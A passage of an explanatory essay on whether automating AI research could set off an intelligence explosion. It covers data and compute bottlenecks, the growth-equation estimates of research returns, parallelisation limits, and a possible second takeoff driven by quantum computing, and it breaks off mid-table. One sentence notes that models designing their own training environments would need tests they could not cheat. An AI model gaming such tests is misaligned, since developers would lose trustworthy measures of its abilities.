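Language models could make useful training data by thinking for longer, but that takes a lot of compute. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, and training on it takes roughly six. If a model generates 100 tokens for each one worth keeping, making the data takes about 33 times as much compute as training a model of the same size on it.

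Forethought accepts that this would slow an explosion but argues that it would not stop the acceleration. Suppose successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, halving each time. If poor data makes every advance take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The whole series then takes 36 months instead of 24, but each advance still takes half as long as the last.

This reply works only if the handicap stays constant, as Forethought assumes. If good data became harder to make at every step, so that the delay factor rose from 1.5 to 3 to 6, all three steps would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. The *k*² argument has a handicap that grows in this way. There is some evidence that the effect is small. In many areas data quality has already been approaching the best human level, and Forethought thinks it plausible that software progress there has not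 slowed.

A shortage of data could still delay the start of an explosion without preventing it. Forethought finds it plausible that shortages will delay the automation of AI research, because companies have plenty of code but far fewer records of good judgement about which experiments to run. They might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a similar view, that unsolved problems will significantly lengthen forecasts of a takeoff in under a year. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, also allows for a later explosion.

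### Research that nobody can score automatically

Reinforcement learning exceeds human performance only where there is a reliable reward. Nathan Lambert, a language model researcher, thinks much of AI research lacks one. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says a runaway process needs models that can keep producing better models, improvements that grow from one model to the next, and a loop that doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He thinks that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

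Lambert's main example is the gap between improving a number and improving a model. Agents can already run experiments to reduce a model's prediction error, and tools such as Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch have made this popular. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful to people. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. An agent that is very good at improving one score might be poor at this work.

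Lambert wrote in March 2026, before the year's most famous mathematical results. Those results should make anyone less confident about what models cannot do, but they don't settle Lambert's point, because a proof has a clear standard of success. Patel offers a better reply, based on the history of reasoning models. Developers first got these models to work by training them on problems from high-school mathematics and simple programming, and the models then became useful in many other fields. If training on easy-to-score problems also improves judgement, AI companies won't need a separate score for every part of research.

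The evidence on this is mixed. Forethought, which thinks an explosion is possible, says that skills from reinforcement learning still transfer only to a fairly limited extent. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* illustrates how slow it can be to correct failures one at a time instead. Developers build special environments in which models practise. Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, says an engineer spends a week on each one to correct a single observed failure. At that rate, an engineer could deal with about 50 failures a year. Models might take over this work too, but they would need to notice their own weaknesses and design tests they could not cheat.

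The essay concludes that AI's uneven abilities will last longer than people expect. A company might therefore automate AI research without getting a system that is better than people at everything. Uneven abilities would hinder general superintelligence, but not necessarily an explosion. AI could still make several years of progress in months, mostly in fields where software can score the results.

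### Whether language models are the wrong kind of system

Some sceptics think LLMs have a deeper weakness, which is that they need too many examples to learn from. A person can often learn a new skill from a few, whereas a model may need thousands or millions. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) includes the argument that LLMs learn so slowly that their labour would not bring the inventions needed for superintelligence much sooner. People with the same data centres might make those inventions about as quickly. The argument applies especially to rare conceptual breakthroughs, such as a new branch of mathematics, for which there may not be enough examples even in principle.

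Forethought describes how slow learning could interfere with AI research. Today's models learned to understand the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that discuss or use it, not from reading the paper that introduced it. If AI invented a replacement for the transformer, no such material would exist for it. AI could therefore match human researchers on methods it had learned from people but fall behind them on its own inventions. Models could write tutorials for their successors, but models often learn less well from model-written text than from human text.

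A learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does could remove the weakness, and Forethought expects AI researchers in a data centre to look for one. A good learning algorithm usually works in many fields, even though the skills of a network trained with it may be narrow. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, used the same learning method to master both games. With an algorithm as efficient as human learning, companies could collect the data for most jobs in a few months.

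The dispute is then about whether systems that learn slowly can discover a fast way to learn. There is no good evidence on whether a better learning algorithm would be a new combination of known ideas, like many results in mathematics, or would depend on a concept nobody has thought of yet.

If LLMs designed a different kind of system that then took over, the first part of the forecast would still be right, because an LLM would have started the process. The criticism that LLMs are the wrong architecture refutes the forecast only if LLMs also cannot find the right one.

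### Slow adoption outside AI companies

According to *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world about as quickly as electricity or the internet did. Those technologies took decades to change how people live.

Even AI much cleverer than people would probably face delays. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, say that generally superhuman systems might not greatly accelerate technological progress. Scientists would still have to run experiments, companies would have to set up supply chains for specialised materials, and new products would have to comply with regulations. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still need to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time.

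Current experience is consistent with slow adoption. Even Patel says that information technology is about 1% of the economy and that well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. Most work has no pass-or-fail check like a program's tests. A model can therefore be very useful to programmers and still have little effect on the overall economy.

But an intelligence explosion needs one leading company to use AI in its own research, not adoption by hospitals or factories. Companies have strong reasons to do this quickly. In September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI reportedly called automating AI research the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. In Forethought's scenario, AI improves rapidly inside a data centre before it learns thousands of other jobs.

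*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that AI research could accelerate dramatically while most of the public and most policymakers noticed little difference, and that commentators would then dismiss the idea as hype. Slow adoption is therefore a weak objection to the claim that AI progress itself will explode, though it is a strong objection to the claim that AI will quickly transform daily life.

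The slow-adoption argument began as one about the rest of the economy, but slow adoption could also delay an explosion by reducing AI companies' funding. If customers were slow to find uses for better models, investors might lose patience, and the companies might be unable to pay for enough computing power to automate their research.

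## The case that quantum computing would bring a second takeoff

The idea that quantum computers would drive a later takeoff has received much less attention than the forecast about language models. Writers on the singularity have mentioned quantum hardware for decades, usually in a list of technologies that might matter. People who work on quantum computers have recently made a fuller case that AI will come to depend on these machines. Some of their arguments support only a prediction of faster science, without a takeoff in AI.

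### Early mentions by Bostrom and Goertzel

Neither the philosopher Nick Bostrom nor the AI researcher Ben Goertzel relied on the idea that quantum computing would bring a second takeoff, though later writers sometimes trace it to them. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century. He estimated that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Extrapolating the growth of conventional computing power, he calculated that the fastest machines would match the brain between 2004 and 2024, depending on the assumptions. He mentions quantum computing only in a note about the longer term, which says we should consider molecular nanotechnology "and maybe quantum computing". He expected AI to help build better AI, but on ordinary processors, and he assumed that quantum effects play no important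 part in human thought.

Goertzel hedged in the same way in 2013. He expected the singularity to involve genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics, new computing hardware and "maybe" quantum computing, with AI driving the rest. His reasons for thinking human-level AI was near were powerful conventional computers, better algorithms, robots and virtual worlds, cognitive science and the internet. Neither man's argument depends on quantum computers working. Kurzweil's 2005 book also listed quantum computing among the possible successors to flat silicon chips, but he thought carbon nanotubes were the most likely.

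The strongest recent case is *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, by Spiropulu and Neven (2026). Maria Spiropulu is a particle physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum AI laboratory, so he has a professional stake in the answer. They predict that by 2056, a century after the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, AI will have become "Quantum AI", meaning AI with access to quantum computers. They supply most of the arguments needed to defend a second takeoff, though they don't predict a singularity.

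They also suggest that consciousness may arise from quantum processes, in which case only quantum hardware could extend it. Even if they are right, that would not show that quantum computers could speed up AI research.

### Training and running AI in fewer steps

The most direct route to a second takeoff would be a quantum computer that trains AI models much faster. Spiropulu and Neven assume that the number of training examples grows in step with the number of weights, and they call both *n*. Going through the data *t* times on ordinary chips then takes effort proportional to *t* × *n*². They cite a proposed quantum algorithm that would train certain neural networks with an effort of about *n* + *t* × log *n*. The first *n* is the effort of loading the data into a quantum memory, which has to happen only once, and each pass through the data then adds only about log *n*.

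If *n* is a trillion and the model sees the data once, the ordinary method scales as 10²⁴ and the quantum method as roughly 10¹². These figures describe how the effort grows, not how long training takes, and a quantum step would be much slower than a step on an ordinary chip. But even if each quantum step took a million times as long, the quantum computer would still be a million times faster overall, which would transform AI.

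The difficulty is that the algorithm needs quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let the computer look up many pieces of data at once in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven call large-scale QRAM "still aspirational" and say that nobody knows how to make it both fast and resistant to errors at an acceptable cost. A defender would also have to show that the algorithm works for the kind of network in a language model, and that a company could read out the finished weights without losing the advantage.

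Other possible gains don't need this memory. For many optimisation problems, a quantum computer could find equally good solutions in quadratically fewer steps, so a problem that takes a million steps might take only a thousand. Quantum links might also reduce how much data distant data centres have to exchange when they train a model together. Spiropulu and Neven admit that nobody knows whether such theoretical advantages will matter in practice, since today's quantum computers are too small for datasets of a useful size. They add that researchers discovered the value of ordinary neural networks by experiment and still can't fully explain it. The lack of proof is therefore not a strong reason to think quantum methods will fail, though it gives no reason to expect a takeoff.

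Some companies have been much less cautious. *Sorting out the confusion on quantum computing utility* (Ezratty, 2025) reports claims that quantum computers would soon run LLMs more efficiently than conventional supercomputers with Nvidia chips. The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, thinks people find this plausible because AI needs enormous amounts of calculation and they have heard that quantum computers calculate very fast. But quantum computers speed up only some kinds of calculation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, sees almost no overlap between the companies trying to solve the technical problems and those selling investors and governments a story about revolutionising machine learning.

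### A forum prediction for 2030 and 2040

On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, the opening post of the thread *quantum advantage in learning from experiments* said that quantum computing could speed up machine learning exponentially for certain problems. The poster worried that companies might use it to train much larger AI systems, which would make a hard takeoff more likely. One commenter agreed and said a hard takeoff would be "virtually guaranteed" if quantum computers became practical for AI. The commenter predicted that if AI companies routinely use quantum computers by 2030, a hard takeoff will happen by 2040.

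Replies in the thread pointed out that the research behind the post had little to do with ordinary machine learning. It concerned experiments on physical systems, and the advantage appears only if the experiment's output is a quantum state. Spiropulu and Neven describe the same work, which Google's team published in 2022 with researchers from Caltech, Harvard and elsewhere. A quantum computer that processes quantum states directly can learn about them from exponentially fewer examples than a system that must measure them first. This could be very useful for analysing signals from quantum sensors, but language models learn from text and code, which are ordinary data.

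The prediction is also weaker than it sounds. The commenter predicted what would follow from an event, not that the event would happen, and otherwise expected a slow takeoff. AI companies might routinely use quantum computers for chemistry without training models any faster. And if language models caused a hard takeoff on their own in the 2030s, the prediction could come true without any contribution from quantum computers.

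### Growth after conventional chips stall

Quantum computers might matter even if they brought no sudden gain in training, because ordinary chips cannot improve forever. Spiropulu and Neven argue that AI has advanced mainly because hardware has. Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957, and researchers developed the standard training method in the 1970s and 1980s, but neither achieved much until computers became far more powerful. Now cost and energy are becoming obstacles. They estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, as much as a nuclear power plant produces in ten hours. They reason that physics determines which operations any computer can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set of operations that physics allows.

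That conclusion follows only if quantum computers can do a large part of AI's work more cheaply than ordinary chips. They would also have to do more than restore the old pace. Suppose ordinary chips doubled in speed every two years until they stalled, and quantum computers then improved at the same rate. Most work would return to its earlier trend. Searches with a quadratic speedup would do better, because twice as many steps would cover four times as many possibilities. The size of a feasible search would then double every year instead of every two. That growth is faster but still a steady exponential, and it applies only to some tasks.

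Another LessWrong post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, connects the argument to energy. Ordinary chips must give off a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit, for every bit they erase. The post's author thinks this rules out an intelligence explosion on ordinary computers, but that a slower singularity has already begun on them. Quantum computers can in principle calculate without erasing bits, so the author thinks they would favour an explosion, but doubts they will be practical before 2100.

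This is close to a two-stage forecast, though the author doesn't expect the second stage this century. One commenter objected that physical limits lie so far above today's machines that we can learn almost nothing about a takeoff from them, and asked why an explosion would no longer count if it took a week instead of a day. Others noted that AI might find better designs that get more from the same computing power. If these commenters are right, ordinary computers might leave no gap for quantum computers to fill.

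### Simulating molecules and materials

Quantum computers might also speed up technology as a whole by simulating matter. Molecules obey quantum mechanics, and the computation needed to simulate them exactly on an ordinary computer generally grows exponentially with the number of interacting particles. A quantum computer can simulate many molecules much more efficiently because it follows the same physical laws. Better simulations could help people develop drugs, fusion reactors and materials for electronics.

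Spiropulu and Neven compare a quantum computer to a laboratory that scientists can program. It would give ordinary AI training data that are hard to get from real experiments. For example, the usual magnetic resonance measurements often fail on proteins attached to cell membranes. Scientists took fifty years to assemble the database that let AI predict how proteins fold, so a faster source of data could be very valuable. Google and the University of California, Berkeley have already shown that the behaviour of atomic nuclei can reveal the shapes of small organic molecules, and a larger quantum computer might extend the method to proteins. Spiropulu and Neven also estimate that recording one second of data under the conditions inside fusion fuel would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, whereas a quantum computer could feasibly simulate those conditions.

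This is the most convincing use of quantum computers, because the advantage comes from the nature of the problem, but it is a less direct route to an AI takeoff. The simulations would have to reveal materials that nobody could have found as quickly by other means. Manufacturers would then have to use those materials to produce much better chips or cheaper power, and AI companies would have to use these to make much faster progress. If any step failed or took decades, the world might get a boom in chemistry and medicine but no second takeoff.

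Ordinary AI might also need a quantum computer only occasionally. *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* explains that AI can predict many physical systems efficiently once a quantum computer has generated the training data. A few quantum computers could therefore benefit a whole field, but most of the later work would run on conventional chips.

### Superintelligent AI as the builder

A fourth argument, unlike the first three, explains why the quantum surge should come after the one from language models. Useful quantum computers are extremely hard to build, but a first takeoff would supply millions of AI systems to research them around the clock. Problems that might have taken people decades could then take a few years.

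AI is already helping to develop quantum computers. Google's AlphaQubit uses a transformer to work out which errors have occurred in a quantum calculation, and it had a lower error rate than the best human-designed methods. Google is also exploring AI for designing quantum chips, and AI can help tune and inspect them. Spiropulu and Neven expect a "virtuous cycle" in which AI improves quantum computers and quantum computers improve AI.

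Most of the evidence so far is for AI improving quantum computers. The cycle would drive a takeoff only if quantum computers also made AI research much faster. Even superintelligent designers would need factories to make the parts and time to test them. They might also find algorithms that let ordinary computers do some of the tasks people now want quantum computers for.

Above all, cleverer builders would affect when quantum computers arrive but not what they are useful for, so anyone who relies on this argument still needs one of the others to explain why the machines would speed up AI.

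### The missing defence of the joint claim

In the most plausible version of the whole forecast, language models automate AI research and set off an explosion, which slows when companies run short of chips and power. By then, AI researchers have solved the main engineering problems in quantum computing. The new machines help find better materials for chips and energy, and perhaps train some models in far fewer steps, so progress speeds up again. This requires every stage to succeed, so it is less likely than the first takeoff alone.

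No one has published a developed defence of the claim that language models will set off one singularity and quantum computing a second. Bostrom and Goertzel barely mention quantum computing, and Spiropulu and Neven make a case for quantum AI that doesn't involve a singularity. The closest is a popular article, Quantum Zeitgeist's *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing's Inevitable Role*, which argues that language models have put the world on the "on-ramp" to a singularity and that quantum computing will become necessary when ordinary computers no longer suffice. But it describes quantum computers sustaining that singularity, not starting a second.

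The article is good evidence that the idea circulates among quantum computing enthusiasts, but it does little to support it. It relies heavily on the exponential growth in the number of amplitudes as qubits are added, and doesn't address how little of that information a measurement can return. Quantum Zeitgeist also cites Google's GNoME, an AI system that identified 2.2 million crystal structures, as part of a loop between AI and quantum computing. But GNoME is a conventional AI system, so its success suggests that the search for new materials can speed up a great deal without quantum computers.

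## Whether research gains outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas

People usually find the easier improvements first, so a field needs more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues cite similar evidence from agriculture and drug development.

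For progress to accelerate, an automated workforce would have to grow fast enough to offset this rising difficulty. Most attempts to predict whether this would happen use an equation from economics.

### The growth equation

The equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form, where ^ means "to the power of":

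dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *E* is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers at work.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

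The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time software quality doubles.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

When software quality doubles, the bottom of the fraction grows by a factor of 2^β. While people do the research, a company has to hire more of them to offset this. Under full automation, better software enlarges the workforce. If a model needs half as much compute to run, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, so *E* doubles and the top of the fraction grows by a factor of 2^λ. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ ÷ 2^β, or 2^(λ−β).

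Progress in an automated research loop accelerates if λ is larger than β, is exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is greater than 1.

We can also estimate r from the past. If software improved at a steady rate while people did the research, E^λ must have grown at the same rate as A^β. Software quality then doubled r times for every doubling of research effort.

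The same calculation for chips gives an r of about 5. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. An r above 1 causes no explosion as long as people do most of the research. But Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as researchers. Adding researchers without adding equipment would have achieved less, so the r that matters for a software-driven explosion is lower.

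### What the equation predicts

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long better software has recently taken to double training efficiency. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next one takes 76% as long.

Suppose instead that ideas get harder to find more quickly and β is 1.68. Then λ − β is −0.28 and r is about 0.83, so each doubling takes 21% longer than the one before.

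| Doubling of software quality | Time it takes if r = 1.39 | Total time | Time it takes if r = 0.83 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 5.5 months | 10 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 6.6 months | 17 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 9.8 months | 2.9 years |
| 9th | 16 days | 17 months | 21 months | 8.3 years |
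| 20th | 19 hours | 19 months | 15 years | 83 years |

With r at 1.39, the software improves about 500-fold (nine doublings) in about 17 months, compared with 40 months at today's pace. Progress is then more than ten times faster, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late, so the company is only about two years ahead of the present trend at that point. With r at 0.83, the same 500-fold improvement takes more than eight years, even though AI does all the research.

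The column for r = 1.39 also shows that the equation cannot hold for long. As in Solomonoff's model, the doubling times have a finite sum, here 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. The 40th doubling would take about five minutes. But every doubling from the third onwards would already take less than three months, which is how long a long training run can last. The equation might therefore fail well before progress became ten times faster, unless companies found ways to improve models without training new ones from scratch.

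Ord attributes the infinite result to assuming that every improvement speeds up research immediately. But one AI system needs time to produce the next, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose this is always three months, and successive systems are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times better than their predecessors. The average time per doubling falls from three months to 11 days, but only four generations fit into a year and each brings a finite gain. Software quality could reach infinity only if the generation time shrank towards zero.

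### Why r alone does not give a date

The speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. The worked example uses a λ of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The researchers who estimated this value consider any λ above 1 unrealistic, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. If λ were 1 and the ratio r were still 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster, instead of 17.

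A lower λ makes a much bigger difference. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which gives an r of 1.25. Each doubling would then take 95% as long as the last. If the first doubling took the same 4.5 months, progress would need about 42 doublings and more than six years to become ten times faster. That many doublings would make the software about four trillion times better, and it might well reach its limits long before then. So even with an r above 1, progress could accelerate too slowly to count as an explosion.

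The reverse is also possible, because these calculations start from today's pace and leave out the jump in the workforce when AI first takes over research. If full automation suddenly increased the effective workforce 100-fold, then with λ at 0.4, progress would become 100^0.4, or about 6.3, times faster. Even if r were 0.83 and this boost gradually faded, the next ten doublings would take about nine months, compared with nearly four years at today's pace. This would meet the definition of an intelligence explosion, at least for a while. But the jump would have to happen quickly, and the extra researchers would need enough chips to test their ideas.

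### Estimates of r

The values in the worked example are averages from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for the research group Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, they took an existing estimate of how quickly the software had become more efficient. They measured research effort by counting published papers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, centred on the value that gives steady exponential growth, and calculated which of them fitted the data best.

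The central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. On these figures, an explosion looks more likely than not once AI does all the research. But the 90% intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, were very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only range entirely above 1.

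The ranges are wide partly because each field supplied only an average rate of progress, not a year-by-year record. Computer chess has a much better record because ratings track the strength of successive programs. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found an r of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish, close to the slower case in the table. Chess may be a poor guide to language models, but an r below 1 in the field with the best data casts doubt on the case for an explosion.

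Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort inside a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly that share of research spending. With that weighting, research effort doubled about 1.66 times a year. Software efficiency tripled each year, or doubled about 1.59 times. Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an r of about 0.96, so by this method the loop falls just short of accelerating.

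*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and estimates r at about 1, because it assumes that software efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. The result changes greatly under other estimates of software progress that the paper lists. The value of r would be 0.83 if efficiency in training the largest models grew only 2.5-fold a year, and 2.1 if efficiency across the whole development process grew 10-fold a year.

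Dividing growth rates this way may also be unreliable. Erdil and colleagues found that it probably overstated r substantially for computer chess. The current evidence therefore fits an r slightly below 1, at which a fully automated loop would slow down, about as well as an r slightly above 1, at which it would speed up.

### Software gains that depend on more compute

The most serious problem with these estimates is that AI companies were rapidly buying more chips during the years they cover. Some of the progress that researchers attributed to better software may have come from the extra compute. In that case, r would be lower in an explosion that had to run on a fixed stock of chips.

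*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers replaced a small transformer's newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total to less than 100-fold.

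Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Before the transformer, researchers commonly used a network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) for language. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated that the switch to early transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text cut it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

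The transformer therefore became more valuable each year partly because companies were training larger models, even when nobody improved its design. This means the measured rate of software progress depends on which baseline the models are compared with. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

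If the stock of chips stopped growing, this source of progress would disappear. An automated workforce could still invent a new kind of network, and a company with today's chips would get the full benefit immediately. But an explosion would need many such inventions in quick succession. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains, which suggests inventions of this size are rare.

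The exact numbers are less certain than the general pattern. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and a small error in the trend would become enormous if the trend were extrapolated to the largest models. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on better training data, which might help models of any size.

Researchers also need chips to run experiments. In one simple version of the model, Ho and Whitfill assume that compute contributes two-thirds of research effort. If only the number of AI researchers grows, r falls to a third of its estimated value, which lowers their highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6. The true reduction depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ).

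### Problems with counting researchers and measuring software

Published papers are a rough measure of research effort because ideas spread between fields. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past parts of a network, which owe a lot to computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out the people who developed that idea. But leaving researchers out biases the estimate of r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from the number counted.

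Ho and Whitfill think their estimate of r based on OpenAI may be too low because it leaves out academic research. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would reduce the measured growth in research effort. The same software progress would then have required fewer doublings of effort, which means a higher r.

The output is also hard to measure. The equation assumes that doubling software quality doubles the research workforce, which is true by definition if "quality" means how efficiently a model runs. But existing estimates of r for AI measure how efficiently a model can be trained. More efficient training produces a more capable model, not twice as many copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is worth.

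The value r must exceed for progress to accelerate depends on how much doubling training efficiency adds to the effective workforce. The threshold would be about 1.7 if doubling efficiency added only 50% to the workforce, but about 0.63 if it tripled the workforce. This uncertainty could therefore strengthen the case either for or against acceleration.

Ord points out that a model based only on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill add that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. In this model the share never reaches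 100%, so people always have some work left, and efficiency gains can't keep accelerating progress unless AI also learns to do more of the remaining tasks.

Better measurement could also raise estimates of r. Most estimates consider only the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. They leave out later training and better tools for agents, which have become important sources of progress.

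### How many researchers can usefully work at once

The growth equation puts no upper limit on the value of extra researchers, which implies that enough of them could improve software 1,000-fold in an afternoon. Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this cannot be right. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

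AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so a company with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't finish each one instantly. Researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model may be especially likely to pursue the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

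Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on the amount of research effort that people or machines can use at one time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, can raise this ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual condition on r still applies. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

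Automated researchers would probably start with a higher ceiling than people because they can share code and complete records of experiments. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain and thinks automation will probably still lead to a technological explosion. But past data provide little evidence of how quickly the ceiling would rise afterwards, because human research teams have never grown fast enough to test it. An r above 1 is therefore weaker evidence for an explosion than the original equation implies.

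### Experiments that would measure r better

It is hard to separate λ from β in historical data because research effort and software quality grew at the same time. An experiment could separate them. Researchers could give teams of different sizes the same software, chips and deadline, and estimate λ from the differences in their progress. They could then keep one team at a constant size and estimate β from how much its progress slowed as it used up the easier ideas.

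Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would be much cheaper than running the same test with people. The results would show how large a group can become before extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises.

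AI companies could run more realistic tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would make progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. If managers thought that twice as many researchers on the same chips would make progress 30% faster, λ for labour alone would be about 0.38. Their guesses might be wrong, but they would come from people who decide how to allocate staff and compute.

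Ho and Whitfill would also randomly vary researchers' compute budgets and test whether ideas that work in small models still work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' results make the second test especially important, because an experiment on small models could miss an invention as valuable as the transformer. But testing at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

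Companies could reduce some of the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for their own research, and little reliable data on the compute used to train models since 2024. Even a precise estimate of r would need regular updates, because it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before that happens.

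## Whether computing power or training time would stop the loop

An automated workforce could suggest a million improvements to a model in a day, but it would still have to find out which worked. AI researchers do this by training models and comparing the results, which takes chips and time. If a company had no more chips than before and each training run took months, most of its automated researchers might be waiting for results.

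### Why extra researchers might need extra chips

Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't contribute directly to a released model.

Chips can't replace good ideas either. Trammell imagines a company that tries every possible model instead of choosing which to test. If a model had 10 trillion weights and each could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions. A device that could store them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

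Research therefore needs both labour and compute, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how well more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Economists usually write the relationship like this:

E = (½ × K^p + ½ × L^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

*E* is research effort, as in the growth equation, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is research labour. All three equal 1 today, and the two coefficients of ½ give compute and labour equal weight. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E = √(K × L).

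If the stock of chips stays fixed, *K* remains 1. When σ is 0.5, p is −1 and the formula simplifies to E = 2L ÷ (1 + L). Ten times as much labour then raises research effort 1.8-fold, and even unlimited labour cannot more than double it. When σ is 1, a million-fold rise in labour raises research effort a thousand-fold.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
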